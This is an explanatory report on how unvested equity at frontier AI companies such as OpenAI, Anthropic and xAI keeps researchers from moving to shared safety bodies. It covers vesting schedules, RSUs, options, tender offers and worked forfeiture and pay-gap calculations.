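# Unvested equity as a barrier to moving AI researchers into shared safety bodies

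## How frontier AI companies pay researchers in equity

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, pay their researchers partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights that can turn into shares. Researchers receive the equity in instalments, usually over about four years, and those who resign early lose the instalments still to come.

Unvested equity makes it harder to hire researchers from frontier AI companies for safety work elsewhere. For example, an organisation that tests new models for dangerous abilities may need someone who has trained such models, and most people with that experience work at a handful of companies. The organisation may be able to offer a decent salary, but the candidate will compare it with a company salary plus two or three years of equity that the company has already promised in writing.

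A *shared body* does AI safety research or testing on behalf of several companies or of the public, and no single company controls it. One example is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is also a shared body. An international laboratory under several governments would count too, though so far such laboratories exist mainly as proposals.

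OpenAI's UK subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, with a wage bill of about £87 million and equity awards of about £168 million, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). Equity made up nearly two-thirds of the average employee's pay. These are accounting totals for all staff, so an individual researcher's split could be quite different.

### A four-year grant, step by step

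Suppose a company's offer letter promises a new researcher 4,800 units of equity, to be earned over 48 months. On the grant date, the researcher has nothing to sell. He or she earns the units by staying at the company, a process called *vesting*.

Vesting traditionally begins with a twelve-month *cliff*, when an employee receives a quarter of the grant at once, here 1,200 units. Anyone who leaves earlier gets none of the grant. The other 3,600 units vest in equal instalments until the fourth anniversary, either 300 a quarter or 100 a month. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes four-year vesting with a one-year cliff as the standard model among start-ups. Walker analyses pay data at the equity-software firm Carta.

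Actual schedules vary from this pattern. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, describes several in its listing prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026). Some awards vest 25% after one year and the rest quarterly. Others start with one-eighth after six months, and some take five years to vest fully. Certain stock options take six years, with nothing vesting in the first two. The prospectus does not match these schedules to particular businesses, so a recruiter has to see an xAI researcher's own grant documents to know how that grant vests.

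Vesting schedules can be changed. SpaceX's equity plan, *Exhibit 10.5* to its listing papers, lets the board decide the timing and terms of each award, and the terms can differ from person to person. In April 2026 the company told staff that a vesting date due in May would come a month early, ahead of its stock market listing. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expected this to ease worries about how much stock staff would have available to sell. A board with that much discretion could presumably also let a grant keep vesting while an employee is on loan to another organisation.

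With only a joining grant, a researcher would have less unvested equity to lose each quarter, and little left by year four. Companies commonly prevent this with top-up grants (also called refreshers), each with its own multi-year vesting schedule. The table shows how many unvested units the same invented researcher, who now gets a top-up of 1,200 units on every anniversary, holds just after each new grant.

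| Years since joining | Unvested from joining grant | Unvested from top-ups | Total unvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A researcher who receives yearly top-up grants always has some unvested equity. If the top-ups are equal and each vests over four years, the unvested total settles at two and a half times the size of one top-up, because the researcher holds all of the newest grant, three-quarters of the one before, half of the one before that, and a quarter of the oldest. Waiting therefore does little to reduce the equity a researcher would forfeit by leaving.

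Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, is not a researcher, but her awards show clearly how grants overlap because the company had to publish them. At the end of 2025 she held options from five grants, the oldest from 2021. SpaceX made the two latest within six months of each other. The second, in October 2025, was a special grant intended partly for retention. A fifth of it vests in September 2027 and the rest vests monthly until September 2031.

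### Options and restricted stock units

The form of the equity also affects how much a researcher loses by resigning. A *stock option* is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the grant date, normally the share's fair value that day. The holder owns no share until they *exercise* the option by paying that price, and they profit only if the share is worth more than that. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's outstanding options, including converted xAI options, had an average purchase price of $10.18. The shares covered by these 496 million options were worth about $37 billion more than their total purchase price, or roughly $75 more per option.

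American tax law treats two kinds of stock option differently. The holder of an ordinary option owes income tax at exercise on the gap between the purchase price and the share's current value. The holder of an *incentive stock option* can defer regular income tax until sale, but may still owe the Alternative Minimum Tax on that gap, under a parallel calculation that affects some people with large paper gains. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, lists this tax among the issues that Anthropic staff may face.

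Researchers who resign normally lose their unvested options immediately. Many plans give them about three months to exercise vested options before they lapse, though some allow years. A researcher with many vested options may therefore need cash for both the purchase price and the tax soon after their company salary stops.

A *restricted stock unit*, or RSU, is a promise to give the holder a share, at no purchase price, once they have met the stated conditions. At a listed company, the usual condition is that the holder keeps working there. Each share's value counts as ordinary income on the day the holder receives it, and the employer typically holds back or sells some of the shares to pay the tax.

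At a private company, the same arrangement would leave staff with a tax bill on shares they cannot sell. Private companies therefore often add a second condition, usually a listing or a sale of the company, which makes the unit a *double-trigger* RSU. X (formerly Twitter) gave such units to all its employees in March 2023. It removed the second condition in 2025, which added $588 million to that year's recorded pay expense. Where the second condition remains, a listing can make tax due on several years of units at once, even if a lock-up (a temporary ban on selling) still prevents staff from selling. Mercer Advisors' *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation Planning* describes this risk.

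A researcher who resigns loses any RSUs that have not met the service condition. If units have met that condition but the company has not yet listed its shares, the outcome depends on the terms of the award. Many awards let the researcher keep these units until a set expiry date.

In 2025, about 51 million RSUs vested across SpaceX and the businesses it later absorbed, and the companies cancelled another 24 million. The cancelled units would normally include those forfeited by employees who left, but SpaceX does not break the figure down.

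### OpenAI's profit participation units

For years, OpenAI paid its staff in something other than ordinary shares, because an unlimited claim on profit did not fit its structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it needed outside money in 2019, it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns at a set multiple of their investment. The cap for the first investors was a hundred times. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

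Staff received *profit participation units*, or PPUs, instead. A PPU was a claim on a share of the company's future profits. It vested over time like other equity, but unlike an option it had no purchase price. OpenAI capped its growth, at one stage at ten times the starting value, so a grant worth $2 million could bring in at most $20 million. In practice, staff sold PPUs through tender offers that the company organised for chosen investors. Staff who resigned lost their unvested units. They were supposed to keep their vested ones, but until 2024 OpenAI threatened those too in its exit papers.

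OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which changed who owned what in the company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by the chair of OpenAI's board, announced it on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control and held equity worth about $130 billion at the time. The recapitalisation removed the profit caps and gave employees regular equity that grows in proportion with everyone else's, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Employees' PPUs became common stock. Newer grants are often RSUs, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026).

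Tax on the older units is still hard to work out. Aspiriant says they typically produce capital gains when the holder sells, which are usually taxed at a lower rate than salary. Mercer Advisors says the treatment depends on the grant date, the plan documents and whether the holder made an 83(b) election, a US tax filing to pay tax on an award at its value on receipt, before it vests. Both firms sell advice to OpenAI staff. Mercer's more careful account is the better starting point for a recruiter working out one person's position, because two colleagues with equal numbers of units may keep different amounts after tax.

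A conversion can change the name, issuer and number of units of a researcher's award without changing its vesting schedule. When SpaceX took over xAI, each xAI option became an option on 0.1433 of a SpaceX share (before a later share split), and the original vesting terms carried over. X's RSUs had already been converted once, into 2.776 xAI units each, so an X unit that was still unvested at the second merger became about 0.4 of a SpaceX unit.

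The differences between companies are narrowing as they go public. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November at $83 a share (GTMnow, 2026, *How Startup Equity Works*). OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June (AP, 2026), and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its listing in 2027. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for Class E stock for employees, which could confuse recruiters. These shares vote on a few limited matters and have no economic rights, so they don't affect what an employee forfeits by leaving.

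### Why companies defer pay

Retention is the most obvious motive. Walker calls the one-year cliff a retention mechanism that technology start-ups have used for decades, and the rest of the vesting schedule serves the same purpose. At the end of 2025, SpaceX still had $4.8 billion of expense to record, over an average of 3.2 years, for awards that staff had not yet earned. That figure covers rocket engineers as well as AI researchers. It is based on grant-date values, so it understates what the awards are worth if the shares have risen since.

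The other large motive for paying in equity is to save cash. OpenAI was set to spend around $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*. A company that is already losing money would struggle to pay that much in cash. Staff paid in equity also take on some of the company's risk in return for a share of the gains, and the company hopes they will think like owners. SpaceX's prospectus calls this "an ownership mindset".

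A company can defer pay without using equity. SpaceX let Shotwell take most of her 2025 long-term award as options vesting over six years, or as RSUs or cash vesting over five. Someone who chose the cash would have had the same reason to stay, because people stay for pay they have yet to receive. A company with enough cash could therefore retain its staff just as firmly by deferring cash.

### The shrinking cliff

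The cliff is the only part of this system that AI companies have clearly loosened. OpenAI cut its cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would remove it entirely, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. The six-month schedule in SpaceX's prospectus is consistent with a shortened cliff at xAI, but the connection is a guess.

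Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. Under a vesting cliff, a recruit whose bold project fails in month five can lose both the job and the whole grant. Walker infers that OpenAI saw missing out on top talent as a bigger danger than someone leaving after six months with a considerable sum. He doubts that most start-ups will copy the change, since few face such competition for staff or have equity that is so easy to sell.

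OpenAI now lets new staff start earning equity on their first day, but they still earn it gradually. The headline about ending the "vesting period" is therefore misleading, and the difference matters a good deal to a shared body. Here is what the hypothetical researcher, with 4,800 units vesting quarterly and no top-ups, would forfeit under each rule.

| Month of resignation | Lost with 12-month cliff | Lost with 6-month cliff | Lost with no cliff |
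|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,500 |
| 11 | 4,800 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 13 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The reform is worth 900 units to the researcher in month eleven but nothing from month twelve, because by then all the equity held back by the cliff has vested and the three schedules coincide. If a top-up grant had its own cliff, dropping that cliff too would let a leaver keep up to three quarterly instalments of the latest top-up, but would not affect older grants.

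So the reform helps people who are joining a company, including those who return after two years at a government institute, because their new grant starts vesting immediately. It does almost nothing to help a shared body recruit an experienced researcher who is partway through a grant.

According to GTMnow, Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so more than four in five had joined within the previous 21 months. On a standard four-year schedule, all of these recruits would still have had more than half of their joining grant left to vest, whatever the length of the cliff.

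## Calculating what a researcher forfeits by leaving

After reading a candidate's grant documents, a recruiter works out what the grants are worth in money. *Forfeiture* is the value of the unvested equity that the researcher loses by resigning. The *pay gap* is the future salary and new grants the researcher would have received from the company, minus what the shared body will pay. Forfeiture happens once, on the last day of employment, while the pay gap grows with every year away.

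### The forfeiture formula

For a single grant, before tax:

forfeiture = unvested units × (current share price − exercise price)

The exercise price is an option's fixed purchase price. For RSUs it is zero. The full calculation has six steps.

1. List every grant separately, including top-ups, with its date, type, number of units and vesting schedule.
2. Count the units in each grant that will still be unvested on the planned last day at the company. Leave out units that have met their service condition and await only a listing, if the award lets a leaver keep them.
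3. Multiply each count by the current share price, less the exercise price for options. If the exercise price is above the share price, enter zero.
4. Add the grants together.
5. Work out how much of the total the researcher would have kept after tax.
6. Repeat the sum at a lower share price.

Step 3 needs a share price, which is easy to find for a listed company. For a private company, the nearest substitute is the price in its latest tender offer, which may be months old.

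A researcher's loss is the after-tax value of the forfeited RSUs, but a shared body that wants to replace them needs to budget for the pre-tax value. A researcher who would have paid half of the RSUs' value in income tax loses only the other half in spendable money. However, the replacement payment is normally taxable as pay too, so it has to match the full pre-tax value to leave the researcher no worse off.

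Step 6 uses a lower share price because the researcher would have received the shares over several years, and nobody knows what they will be worth by then. The current price already reflects what investors expect, so a recruiter has no reason to assume it will fall. But a researcher with most of their wealth in one company may reasonably value an unvested share at less than an outside investor would pay for it. Whoever does the calculation should either lower the price or apply a discount for risk, but not both, because that would count the same risk twice.

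A researcher who had already planned to quit in a year forfeits only the units that would have vested in that year if they join the shared body now. The recruiter can't verify such a plan, but it explains why two people with identical grants may react differently to the same offer.

### A worked example

Suppose a company grants a researcher 200,000 RSUs worth $4 million, at a share price of $20, and the grant vests evenly over four years. After 18 months, 75,000 units have vested and 125,000 have not. If the share price has risen to $83 by then, the researcher would forfeit about $10.4 million by resigning, more than two and a half times the whole grant's original value.

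The table repeats the sum with other prices and other kinds of award, always after 18 months.

| Award | Unvested units | Current price | Forfeiture before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSUs granted at $20 | 125,000 | $83 | $10.4 million |
| The same RSUs, price halved | 125,000 | $41.50 | $5.2 million |
| The same RSUs, no rise since the grant | 125,000 | $20 | $2.5 million |
| $4 million of RSUs granted at $83 | about 30,100 | $83 | $2.5 million |
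| Options with a $20 exercise price | 125,000 | $83 | $7.9 million |
| The same options, price halved | 125,000 | $41.50 | $2.7 million |

The rise in the share price accounts for $7.9 million of the $10.4 million. A colleague who accepted the same $4 million offer at a share price of $83 would forfeit only $2.5 million at the same point in the schedule. Even if the share price halved, the researcher with the older grant would forfeit twice as much as this colleague would at the full price.

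For RSUs, a recruiter can get the same result more quickly by multiplying the grant's original value by the fraction still unvested, and then by the current share price divided by the price at grant. Here that is $4 million × 0.625 × 4.15. The offer letter and today's date give the first two numbers. The third usually matters most, and it depends on when the person joined, so a shared body can't budget for forfeiture by seniority alone, as it would for salaries.

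Options lose a larger proportion of their value than RSUs when the share price falls. If the price halves, the RSUs in the example lose half their value and the options lose about two-thirds, because the exercise price stays at $20. An option with a very low exercise price behaves almost like an RSU.

The amount forfeited can also depend heavily on the leaving date. If the grant vests quarterly, each instalment is 12,500 units, or just over $1 million at $83. A researcher who resigns the day before a vesting date loses one more instalment than someone who waits until the day after. A recruiter who is flexible about the start date can sometimes save the candidate that instalment at no cost.

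Resigning for only two years doesn't reduce the loss, because a resignation normally cancels all 125,000 of the researcher's unvested units. Of these, 100,000 would have vested during the two years, worth $8.3 million at $83 each. If the researcher later returns, the old grant doesn't revive, and any new one will be priced at the share price at that time.

### Why the pay gap needs its own sum

Suppose the same company would keep paying this researcher a $400,000 salary and grant new equity worth $1 million each year. A shared body offers $200,000 and no equity. The pay gap is $1.2 million a year, or $2.4 million for a two-year stay. This counts each new grant at its value on the day the company would make it, because the fact that an earlier grant quadrupled doesn't mean new ones will.

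This sum should exclude the existing grant. A candidate may truthfully say they make $4.5 million a year, of which $4.15 million comes from 50,000 old units that vest annually, valued at $83 each. If the recruiter enters $4.5 million as the company's pay and then adds the forfeiture, they double-count the units due to vest over the next two years, which are worth $8.3 million in the example.

The main reason to keep the forfeited equity and the pay gap separate is that they have different remedies. Under a *secondment*, the researcher works at the shared body for a fixed term while remaining employed by the company. If the company lets the old grant keep vesting, the forfeiture falls from $10.4 million to nothing. The pay gap remains $2.4 million if the researcher takes the shared body's salary and the company makes no new grants. A one-off payment to replace the lost equity would also leave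 the pay gap unchanged. Only a secondment on full company pay, with new grants, would remove both losses.

Whether the pay gap or the forfeited equity is larger also depends on how long the researcher stays in the new job. With the old grant, the pay gap would take almost nine years to reach the $10.4 million forfeited. With the grant made at $83, it exceeds the forfeiture after little more than two years. Someone who intends to make a career at a government institute may therefore care more about salary than about the forfeited grant, particularly if they joined their company recently. A recruiter who sees only a combined total of several million dollars could easily offer that person compensation for the grant when a higher salary might matter more.

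### Anthropic's unvested shares

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it possible to apply the formula to a whole frontier AI company. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the company's final prospectus, which lists 1,026,660,010 RSUs that had not met their service condition on 19 November. At the $83 offering price (Anthropic, 2026), these unvested RSUs were worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

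Press reports gave much larger numbers. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives $232 billion as the value of all outstanding options and RSUs at the offer price. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimate of $433 billion for everything that the employees and the seven cofounders owned at the first day's closing price. Both totals include wealth that a researcher would keep after resigning, so neither measures forfeiture.

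Losses from options are harder to estimate because the prospectus combines vested and unvested options in one total. It lists 1,774,342,693 options with an average exercise price of $2.91. At $83, they were worth about $147 billion, or $142 billion after the cost of exercising them. A recruiter can't simply add this to the $85 billion, because researchers who leave can normally keep vested options if they exercise them in time. Average forfeiture would be $16 million, from RSUs alone, if every option had already vested, and about $43 million if none had. The very low exercise price suggests that many of the options date from Anthropic's early years and have vested, which would put the true average nearer the bottom of that range. This is an inference, though, and the range is too wide to use for planning.

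The average also doesn't show what any particular employee holds. EconoTimes points out that the prospectus gives only totals, not how they are divided among workers. Hill, a private-markets investment firm, has modelled the division of total holdings, vested and unvested together. Fore reports Hill's estimate that 598 employees other than the founders had at least $100 million each, while the average was more than $44 million. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, adds Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million. If these estimates are right, the median employee had around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, and the 598 employees made up about 11% of the staff but held at least a quarter of the total.

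The richest employees may not have the most unvested equity. The earliest employees are the richest, but much of what they own has probably vested. Someone who joined in early 2025 received equity when the company was worth far less than it is now, and has more than half of a joining grant left to earn. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives $965 billion for May 2026. Judging from the first day's closing value that Cameron reports, the offer price valued the company at roughly $1.08 trillion.

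The next table applies the shortcut formula to every $1 million of RSUs granted at each of those valuations, assuming monthly vesting over four years and no cliff.

| Date of grant | Company valuation | Unvested at the listing | Forfeiture per $1 million granted, at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 58% | up to $10.3 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 71% | up to $4.2 million |
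| May 2026 | $965 billion | 90% | up to $1.0 million |

These figures are upper limits because Anthropic issued new shares, so its share price rose by less than the value of the company. Even so, the researcher with the smallest fraction left to vest has by far the most to lose. The fourfold rise in the invented example is much smaller than the rise a real Anthropic recruit from March 2025 may have seen.

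Any figure for a listed company also needs a date, because the share price changes. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell below the offer price the following week. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached an intraday record of $124.17, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business paper 每日经济新闻.

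| Price | 125,000 unvested RSUs | Average unvested RSUs per Anthropic employee |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low in late November) | $9.2 million | $14.3 million |
| $83 (offer price) | $10.4 million | $16.1 million |
| $97.17 (first close) | $12.1 million | $18.8 million |
| $106.45 (close on 30 November) | $13.3 million | $20.6 million |
| $124.17 (record on 4 December) | $15.5 million | $24.1 million |

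The shares had fallen back to $114.44 by 9:47 on the morning of the record. That drop alone cut the value of the 125,000 units in the example by $1.2 million. If a shared body negotiates with a candidate for six weeks, the forfeiture could change by more than the salary it is offering for the whole appointment.

### OpenAI's pay per employee

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it has published no comparable count of unvested units. The available figures show its annual spending on equity, which is more useful for estimating the pay gap than for estimating what a researcher would forfeit by leaving.

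The 2025 accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary imply an average of about £794,000 in salary and £1.5 million in share awards for each of its 110 staff. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that total staff costs were only £60.7 million in 2024. The subsidiary also does commercial work, and it attributed £117.8 million of its costs to research and development, less than half of its administrative expenses. Its researchers could therefore earn well above or below these averages.

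OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees worldwide, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Quartz notes that this figure comes from financial projections shown to investors, so the audited number may differ. It is still the latest average reported with a headcount.

OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which also cites the Journal. At that rate, it would total $10.4 billion over a full year, compared with about $6 billion in 2025. The average per employee would still be $1.5 million if OpenAI has grown to about 6,900 staff, and higher if it has fewer.

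A recruiter who knows the pattern of grants can roughly estimate forfeiture from an annual expense. For an employee who receives equal four-year grants every year, unvested equity varies between one and a half and two and a half times the size of one grant. At $1.5 million a year, that is about $2.3 million to $3.8 million at grant-date prices. A recent recruit with a single four-year grant that costs the company $1.5 million a year would have started with $6 million unvested. Any rise in OpenAI's value since the grant dates adds to these amounts. Fortune put the company's reported valuation at $830 billion in February 2026, and Ingham writes that by October it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

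Anthropic's accounts show that a company's annual expense for stock-based pay can be far less than what staff would lose by leaving. For the third quarter of 2026, the research firm Sacra gives revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable gifts. The adjusted and ordinary results differ by about $3.1 billion, so stock-based pay is unlikely to have exceeded that amount, or just under $600,000 per employee for the quarter. The same employees held unvested RSUs worth an average of $16 million at the offer price. Much of the difference arises because accountants generally record an award at its value on the grant date. They may also have recorded nothing yet for units that depended on a listing.

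### Pay at shared bodies

Government institutes pay far less than these companies and offer no equity. According to its 2025 job adverts, most of the UK AI Security Institute's offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000, combining a base salary and a technical allowance. A researcher at the top of that range would earn £649,000 a year less than the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary. Including the average share award, the gap is nearly £2.2 million a year. The civil service pension is generous by private-sector standards but closes little of that gap.

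US law caps most salaries on the General Schedule, the main federal civil service pay scale, at $197,200 in 2026, though some special hiring authorities allow more. OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was more than seven times that cap, not counting salary. The $10.4 million forfeiture in the worked example equals about 53 years of pay at the cap, and the colleague whose grant was made at $83 would forfeit almost 13 years' worth.

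A nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which measures what frontier models can do, sets its own salaries and can pay more than both government scales allow, but it has no shares to grant either. If it paid $400,000, it would match the salary in the worked example. The researcher would still give up $1 million a year in new grants, as well as the unvested units from the old grant.

These comparisons match company averages with pay ranges and caps, and they cover people who do different jobs. They show the rough size of the pay gap, which is large enough that ordinary errors in the figures wouldn't change the conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence of how much a researcher forfeits by leaving.

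Companies don't publish how their unvested equity is divided among senior researchers, the people a shared body would most want to recruit. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose the awards of directors and top executives, but researchers seldom count as either. Anthropic's totals combine researchers with sales staff, lawyers and everyone else. Hill's figures come from a model of total wealth, so they don't show the division either. The published totals also don't show how many units a typical senior researcher receives in top-up grants, or when the next large instalment is due.

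The candidate has almost all of this information. A statement from the company's equity platform will usually list each grant's type, date, exercise price and remaining vesting dates, which is enough for the first four steps. Candidates may prefer not to show an employer's documents to an outside body, and some may have signed confidentiality terms that forbid it. The recruiter can then send them the formula and a blank spreadsheet, and ask only for the total.

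## Selling vested shares after leaving

A researcher who resigns normally keeps any equity that has already vested, so the forfeiture formula excludes it. But a researcher leaving a private company may be unable to sell those shares, because they don't trade on an exchange and private companies usually forbid transfers without permission. Someone with $6 million in vested shares and little in the bank may not feel able to take a government salary, particularly if the next chance to sell is a year away and the company gives current staff priority. Someone who owes tax on shares they can't yet sell has a further reason to stay until the company arranges a sale, even if they have nothing left to vest.

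### How a tender offer works

A *tender offer* is a sale that a private company organises so people with vested equity can turn some of it into cash. The company controls most of the terms. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes one that OpenAI ran in December 2024, with the Japanese investor SoftBank as the buyer.

1. SoftBank offered $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round two months earlier.
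2. OpenAI limited the sale to people who had received their units more than two years before. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a time when the company had more than 2,000 staff.
3. Each of them could sell up to $10 million of vested stock.
4. They had until 24 December to decide whether to sell, and how much.
5. SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion. The eligible stock was worth $2 billion, so OpenAI also needed a rule for whose sales to cut back if everyone wanted to sell.

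Staff can only accept the price offered or keep their shares, and the price may be months out of date. According to 李's *IPO前再套现*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI planned its August 2026 sale in March, during a funding round that valued it at $852 billion, and used that valuation for the sale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut its target valuation for a new funding round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Employees who sold in August may turn out to have sold cheaply, though OpenAI has not completed a deal at either of the higher figures.

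The holding period matters most to people who joined recently. The researcher in the worked example has 75,000 vested units after 18 months, but under a two-year rule couldn't sell any of them in a sale held that month. If the two years run from the grant date, as Goldman's description suggests, everything that has vested from the joining grant becomes eligible at month 24. If they run from the day each unit vests, the first units don't become eligible until the third or fourth year. A candidate should find out which rule applies before choosing a leaving date.

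The cap per person matters mostly to early employees. OpenAI had raised it to $30 million by October 2025. A researcher with $90 million of vested stock would need three sales at that cap to sell everything, even if the share price stayed the same. OpenAI's last three large sales came about ten months apart, so selling everything would take at least 20 months from the first sale to the last. But someone who has already sold $30 million can presumably afford to work for a public institute while waiting to sell the rest.

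### How OpenAI treated former staff

Before June 2024, OpenAI made it harder for former employees to take part in its share sales, and it penalised those who had joined competitors. A researcher who left for a government institute would probably have avoided that penalty but would still have had worse access than colleagues who stayed. OpenAI could also threaten departing employees with exclusion from the sales, which came to light in the dispute over its exit agreements.

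That June, OpenAI told staff that it had changed its policy so that current and former employees could take part equally. But the rules for the December sale did not treat the two groups equally. Current employees could sell up to the full $10 million each, whatever the demand. Former employees were guaranteed only $2 million, and could sell more only if SoftBank still had money left after buying from current staff.

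Suppose current staff had offered $1.2 billion of stock in that sale and former staff $800 million. SoftBank's $1.6 billion would have bought everything the current staff offered, leaving $400 million for the former staff, who would have sold half of what they offered. If OpenAI had treated both groups equally, each would have sold 80%. With current staff served first, a person with $10 million to sell would have received $10 million as a current employee and about $5 million as a former one. The former employee would have kept the unsold shares and could have offered them in a later sale, so leaving would have delayed the sale of those shares.

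The penalty for joining a competitor no longer seems to apply. Goldman points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and helped found Anthropic, appeared to qualify for the December sale if they still owned OpenAI shares.

Former staff could also sell in August 2026, but it is unclear from the news reports whether OpenAI again ranked them behind current staff. OpenAI has recently let former staff sell, but it can set new terms for each sale, so a researcher who leaves today has no guarantee of being allowed to sell later.

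### How much staff have sold

OpenAI's October 2025 sale was far larger than the one a year earlier. About 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a company valuation of $500 billion, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, for a total of $2.25 billion, or about a third of the money. The other 525 averaged about $8.3 million each.

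Sellers had to have held their shares for two years. In October 2025, that rule would have excluded only equity received after October 2023, so someone who joined in early 2023 could have qualified, at least if the two years were counted from the grant date. 36氪's conclusion that the rule shut out everyone who joined after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 therefore doesn't follow. This matters to a shared body because some researchers hired during OpenAI's rapid growth in 2023 could already have sold some equity.

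*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the technology news site The Information that, as of June 2026, early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion over five years. By then, OpenAI had completed at least eight sales, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. The December 2024 and October 2025 sales account for up to $8.2 billion of that, so the others must have been small by comparison. The $14 billion includes investors' sales, so it is not the amount that staff at the two companies had received.

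In August 2026, employees sold about $7 billion more in shares, this time to OpenAI itself rather than to outside investors, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. For an employee, selling to the company works much like selling to SoftBank. But the company has to find the cash, which may limit how often a company that is losing money can buy shares this way.

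Anthropic held fewer sales before its listing. It first bought back staff shares in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale in early 2026, after a funding round at $350 billion. An employee who left between the two sales would have had no company-run way to sell for months, while the company's value rose about sixfold. Holding the shares proved very profitable in that case, but nobody leaving in mid-2025 could have counted on that.

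Companies run these sales partly to keep their staff. Javier Avalos, who heads the private-markets data firm Caplight, told The Information that pressure builds when employees have been fully vested for a long time and still can't sell. A sale may make a researcher more content to stay, but it also gives them savings that would make a much lower salary at a shared body bearable. Candidates whom a recruiter approaches soon after a sale will at least no longer need to wait for one.

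### The deadline for exercising options

Employees who leave lose even their vested stock options if they miss the deadline to exercise them. The deadline is usually three months after the job ends, partly because of US tax law. A company can allow more time, but an incentive stock option exercised after three months loses its special tax treatment and is taxed as an ordinary option.

Suppose the researcher in the worked example has options instead of RSUs, with an exercise price of $20. After 18 months, 75,000 have vested and the shares are worth $83 each. Buying them all costs $1.5 million. The shares are worth $4.7 million more than that, and if these are ordinary options, income tax on the difference at a combined rate of 45% is about $2.1 million. The company normally has to collect this tax at exercise, even from former employees. The researcher therefore needs roughly $3.6 million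 in cash within three months of leaving.

If the shares trade freely, the researcher can exercise all the options, immediately sell about 43,700 shares to cover the purchase and the tax, and keep the other 31,300. At a private company, there may be no buyer until the next tender offer. A researcher who can't raise the money loses the vested options, and the total loss from resigning rises from $7.9 million to $12.6 million. In that situation, the recruiter should add the vested options to the forfeiture calculation.

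Incentive stock options reduce the immediate tax bill, but the law caps them at $100,000 of shares per employee, valued at the grant date, for options that first become exercisable in any one year. At a $20 exercise price, that is 5,000 options a year, so nearly all of this researcher's 75,000 would be ordinary options. At Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91, the limit is about 34,000 a year. The Alternative Minimum Tax is therefore more likely to affect early employees than recent recruits.

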